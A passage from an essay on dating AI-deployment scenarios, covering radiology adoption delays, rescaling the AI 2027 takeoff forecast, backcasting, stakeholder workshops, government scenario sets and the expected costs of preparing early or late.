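A range like this can be wrong in either direction. Medicare paid doctors extra to use the mammography software, so a program without such a payment could spread more slowly. It could also spread faster, since hospitals already run other AI programs and many cannot fill their radiology posts. The International Energy Agency listed real obstacles to solar power and still forecast far too little of it. The official should therefore look for steps that could overlap and for other routes to the same outcome. Having Medicare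 and the insurers decide while the FDA is still reviewing the program would save up to three years. A health service that employs its own radiologists, as Britain's does, would lose no fees and might start first.

Putting a date on each stage also shows which news matters. A perfect program released tomorrow would bring the last date forward by only one year out of sixteen. If Medicare decided to pay for scans that no doctor has read, that would matter more, though it would get much less attention.

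It is difficult to identify everyone who must agree before an AI program is deployed, but hospitals' paperwork can help. Yang, in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, proposes that a hospital document a chain of responsibility before it uses a clinical AI program. The document would name who develops the program, connects it to the hospital's systems, validates it locally, monitors it, reviews incidents, trains the staff and has the authority to switch it off. If any of these roles has no name beside it, the scenario has probably left out a delay.

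Signposts work best if the official writes down in advance how each one would change the scenario. If the FDA clears a program in 2028, for example, every later date moves a year earlier. If hospitals start using one widely before Medicare pays for it, the official has misunderstood what hospitals need and should redo the sequence of events.

### Rescaling a story

Once part of the period a scenario covers has passed, a planner can use the results to adjust the rest. The AI Futures Project describes four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and speed up or slow down the remaining forecast to match. It applied the 65% pace from its February grading of *AI 2027* to the story's takeoff, which runs through 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

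The story came out in April 2025. Its takeoff begins 1.75 years after publication, at the start of 2027, and ends 2.75 years after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last a year and a half instead of one year.

The group also expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which a constant multiplier ignores. To correct for this, it adjusted its computer model of AI progress so that, without the slowdown, the takeoff came at the rescaled date. It then put the slowdown back in, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, which would shorten the takeoff.

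The forecasters kept their own dates alongside these. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 at the time, later than mid-2028, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year, not two. Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

Rescaling is quick and makes a writer respond to evidence, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier. With the 75% that the group reported in the summer, the same division puts the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028. With the 0.17 it had estimated for the speed-up of AI research, the takeoff would not start until 2035. With revenue, which was slightly ahead of the scenario, it would start on time. Using a single average also assumes that events will keep lagging the scenario at the same rate, but progress accelerates during a takeoff by definition.

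Anyone who had planned around mid-2028 to mid-2030 would have had to revise the plan within nine months. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave an AI that could replace human researchers only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts for such an AI forward to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Rescaling each stage of a scenario with its own multiplier is safer. If AI's test scores improve at 75% of the scenario's pace, that is weak evidence of how long Medicare will take to set a fee.

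Signposts for capability need the same care. According to the model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027*, a world on the story's schedule would have AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The project's newer model puts the length at about a year for the same schedule. If AI could complete two-month tasks then, progress would be ahead of the story under the first model and behind it under the second.

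The group itself now doubts this signpost, because it is unclear how long a task AI must complete before a company could do without programmers, and people disagree about whether the trend will steepen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more signposts, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift, the measure it prefers, is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Since a factor of 1 means no help, the group subtracts 1 and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. The method depends on estimates of current uplift, which vary widely.

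### Working backwards

Backcasting starts with a desired future and works back to the steps needed to reach it. Energy researchers developed it for problems that current trends will not solve. Unlike a forecast, a backcast is a plan, so a missed date means that people did not do something, not that the forecaster was wrong.

*Backcasting the Trust Gap* (Yu, 2026) sets a goal for AI diagnosis and works back to three changes needed to reach it. The goal is that by 2040 doctors trust AI as much as it deserves, with a score of at least 90% for routine tasks it does alone and 70% to 85% for suggestions that a doctor checks. In this scenario, by 2030 a verification standard requires a small model on the hospital's own computers to check a large model's diagnosis against medical guidelines. The system passes on the large model's probability only if the guidelines support the diagnosis well enough,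 and otherwise sends the case to a doctor. By 2035, hospitals have a chief AI officer with authority to certify and audit programs. By 2040, medical schools teach students to work with AI and to think about alternative futures.

The most useful part of the plan for judging timing is that Yu says what to do if a step is late. If regulators miss the 2030 date, a voluntary industry standard applies in the meantime, the deadline moves to 2033, and the later steps have less time. If the chief AI officers are not in place on time, small hospitals can share one through a regional body. Most of the scenarios above don't include alternative paths for delays.

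The dates are weak. Yu, who works for a health technology company, chose them without consulting a panel of experts or the people who would have to carry out the reforms, and describes them as hypotheses. They fall at five-year intervals, which suggests that Yu did not base them on how long comparable reforms have taken. The last date, 2040, is also too late for schools to adopt the curriculum, because the goal for that year includes medical graduates with the new training. If schools only adopt it in 2040, the first students to complete all of it at a four-year school will graduate in 2044. The Topol Review makes a similar mistake with its genome-sequenced children. Dating each stage catches such errors because the writer has to ask how old the people in the scene are and when their training began.

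### Stakeholder workshops

A planner can also ask the people who would have to agree. For *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*, Schilder, Keyser and colleagues brought 17 people together for three hours in June 2024 to imagine Dutch radiology in 2040. The participants included radiologists, patients' representatives, laboratory technicians, researchers and employees of scanner and software companies. In small groups, they listed their concerns, wrote scenarios and then looked for opportunities and problems.

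One group imagined AI as a copilot whose findings the radiologist sometimes only has to approve. Another imagined a clinic in a shopping centre and an electric bus that tours the country and scans people for several diseases. A third imagined a screening programme that predicts Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear, so people can learn to live independently for longer.

The researchers had asked participants to assume that hospitals had already adopted AI and to ignore practical matters such as hardware, but obstacles still came up. The copilot group decided that a radiologist must stay responsible for the report, so somebody still has to check the output. It also described independent trials proving the program's value, doctors then adding it to their guidelines, and insurers then agreeing to pay. The bus would need licences and data-sharing agreements with hospitals. In the Alzheimer's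 scenario, insurers might demand the predictions and raise their prices, and the country would need more scanners.

This kind of group exercise is a good way to find steps that a lone writer would miss, but it cannot show when they would happen, because the instructions assumed that adoption would not be a problem. The group also included nobody from an insurer or a regulator, although the participants gave both a decisive role. A planner who wanted dates could invite insurers and regulators and, after the group has written its scenario, ask how long each approval took the last time it was needed.

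### Official scenario sets

Governments usually publish several scenarios at once. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five for British officials, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The office scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* treated job losses as part of adoption. After reviewers objected, the office scored them separately in the new set so that readers would not confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

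| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The separate scores are an improvement. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capability, but in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches the level of a recession. A department that plans for both will not treat a better model as proof that jobs are about to disappear.

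The set still has no scenario like the one radiology would lead us to expect, in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it for much. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption, and that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. Even a score of 1 for adoption means widespread use.

Transformation Economy assumes implausibly fast deployment. AI becomes able to do most of a remote worker's tasks in 2029 and has displaced a large proportion of remote workers by 2030. That gives employers about a year to buy the AI, connect it to their systems, reorganise and dismiss staff. The office lists the necessary changes in firms' behaviour as an assumption, and a department could use the scenario as a severe test, but it should not treat 2030 as a considered estimate of when the unemployment would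 come.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. The experts consulted could not rule out any of the four scenarios. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so a ministry using them has to estimate for itself when AI will be deployed. They use information only up to October 2025, and the best models have since passed the level at which progress stalls in the slowest scenario. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers a similar range with five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

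Neither the British office nor the OECD says how likely each scenario is. Officials can still test a policy against all of them and keep the parts that work in every one. Yang does this for clinical AI with three futures: well-regulated growth, a patchwork of rules, and a clampdown after accidents. In all three, it seems worthwhile to monitor AI continuously, assign responsibility clearly, train doctors to supervise AI, and check for unequal performance.

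Scenarios are popular, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier set and regularly ask for it. This shows demand, but the Office does not compare their policies with those of departments that planned without scenarios. Yang writes that the clinical framework still needs empirical validation. Shell's preparation for the oil shock is the famous success, but it is one case, and the account comes from the man who led the planning. The studies that Newby-Clark and colleagues surveyed had mixed results and measured the accuracy of predictions rather than the quality of decisions.

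A government could directly test whether scenarios improve planning by giving teams the same policy problem, randomly choosing which teams also get a set of scenarios, and having judges rate the plans without knowing which teams had one. Until then, the best case for scenarios is that they cost little and expose missing steps, as happened in the Dutch workshop.

### Inside AI companies and outside them

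Most of the evidence about slow deployment comes from hospitals and roads, which may be poor guides to how AI companies use AI themselves. When such a company finishes a model, it can give it to its own engineers the same day, without a licence, an insurer's approval or a fee from Medicare. Most of the factors in the table for chest X-rays don't apply, leaving only the model's capability and the habits of staff who are unusually keen to use it. METR's estimate of fast progress at Anthropic is therefore compatible with slow deployment in radiology.

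AI companies have bottlenecks too. The AI Futures Project noted in February that Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2, but it inferred a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole, because experiments have to wait for computing power. Governments may also intervene, which could give outsiders a say again.

Conversely, fast uptake inside AI companies does not show that other organisations will change quickly. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, while a wrong diagnosis may take months to come to light. The Government Office for Science adds that gains in easily checked subjects such as coding and mathematics may not carry over to subjects that are harder to check. An AI company also makes, buys and uses its own model and suffers most of the consequences of the model's coding mistakes, so it does not have to persuade anyone else to use it. For the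 official planning radiology training, a doubling of research speed at Anthropic mainly affects the first row of the table, which accounts for one year of the sixteen.

Faster AI research could still speed up deployment elsewhere, partly through competition. In its high-adoption scenarios, the British office assumes that AI becomes much cheaper than a person for the same job, that early adopters take business from slower firms, and that some firms accept the legal risk. This seems plausible for advertising or software, where a newcomer can start trading without permission from rivals or a regulator. It is much less plausible for hospitals, because a new hospital needs licences, insurance and Medicare's approval just as an existing one does.

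The other is that better AI could do some of the slow work, such as analysing trial data, writing applications to the FDA and connecting old computer systems. If it halved every delay in the table except the first, the sequence would take 8.5 years instead of 16 and end in mid-2035, still about five years later than in the story.

How much a planner can learn from the experience of AI companies depends mostly on how many independent organisations have to agree to a deployment. AI companies are a reasonable comparison when one firm can decide alone, but hospitals are a better one when a regulator, a payer and an insurer must all consent.

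### The cost of being early or late

It can be better to prepare for an earlier date than the most likely one. Suppose a hospital group expects a technology to arrive in either 2030 or 2032. Staying ready, by training staff and keeping contracts in place, costs $5 million a year, so being ready two years early wastes $10 million. Being unprepared costs $100 million a year, so being two years late costs $200 million.

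If p is the probability of the early date, preparing for 2030 wastes 10 with probability 1 − p, and preparing for 2032 loses 200 with probability p. Preparing for 2030 is cheaper on average if

200p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/210

which is about 5%. The group should prepare for 2030 even if it thinks that 2032 is far more likely.

If *AI 2027* is an 80th-percentile fast scenario, as Alexander suggested, there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. At that probability, the average loss is 8 from preparing for the early date and 40 from waiting, so a reader could expect the scenario to be too fast and still be right to prepare for it.

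The calculation also helps with official scenario sets that have no probabilities. Officials do not need to know whether a fast scenario has a 10% or a 40% chance if they agree that it is above 5%. But people are poor at telling a 5% chance from a 1% chance, and vivid stories make unlikely events seem more probable. Budgets also limit how many scenarios a department can prepare for. Preparing for twenty different scenarios at 5 a year each would cost 100 a year, as much as the department would lose by being unprepared for one of them.

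The threshold rises with the cost of preparation. If staying ready costs 25 a year, preparing for the early date makes sense only if its probability is above 20%. If it costs 100 a year, as much as being late, the threshold is 50% and the group should prepare for the more likely date.

An irreversible action raises the required probability further. Suppose the hospital group can respond to the early date only by closing its radiology training programme. If the technology then comes late, the group will be short of radiologists for years while it rebuilds the programme and trains new doctors, at a total cost of 400. Closing the programme now is better than waiting until 2032 only if the probability of the early date is above 400/600, or 67%.

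If a reliable signpost will show within a year which date is right, the group's third option is to keep the programme open and decide then. If the early date is right, the group will be one year late and lose 100.

| Choice | Cost if the early date is right | Cost if the late date is right | Average cost at a 20% chance of the early date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare cheaply now | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Wait until 2032 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
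| Close the programme now | 0 | 400 | 320 |
| Wait a year for the signpost, then decide | 100 | 0 | 20 |

With the signpost, closing the programme now makes sense only if the early date is more than 80% likely. When preparation is cheap, the signpost is hardly worth waiting for, because acting now costs less on average than being a year late. Signposts are therefore most valuable for decisions that are hard to undo.

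Most strategies mix decisions that are easy to undo with ones that are hard to undo. A hospital group that takes the chest X-ray story seriously could start collecting its own test scans and teaching radiologists to supervise AI this year, and it would lose little if the story turned out to be ten years too early. It should keep its training posts until the FDA and Medicare have acted. In 2016, before any of the signposts had appeared, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, which was the step that would take longest to undo.
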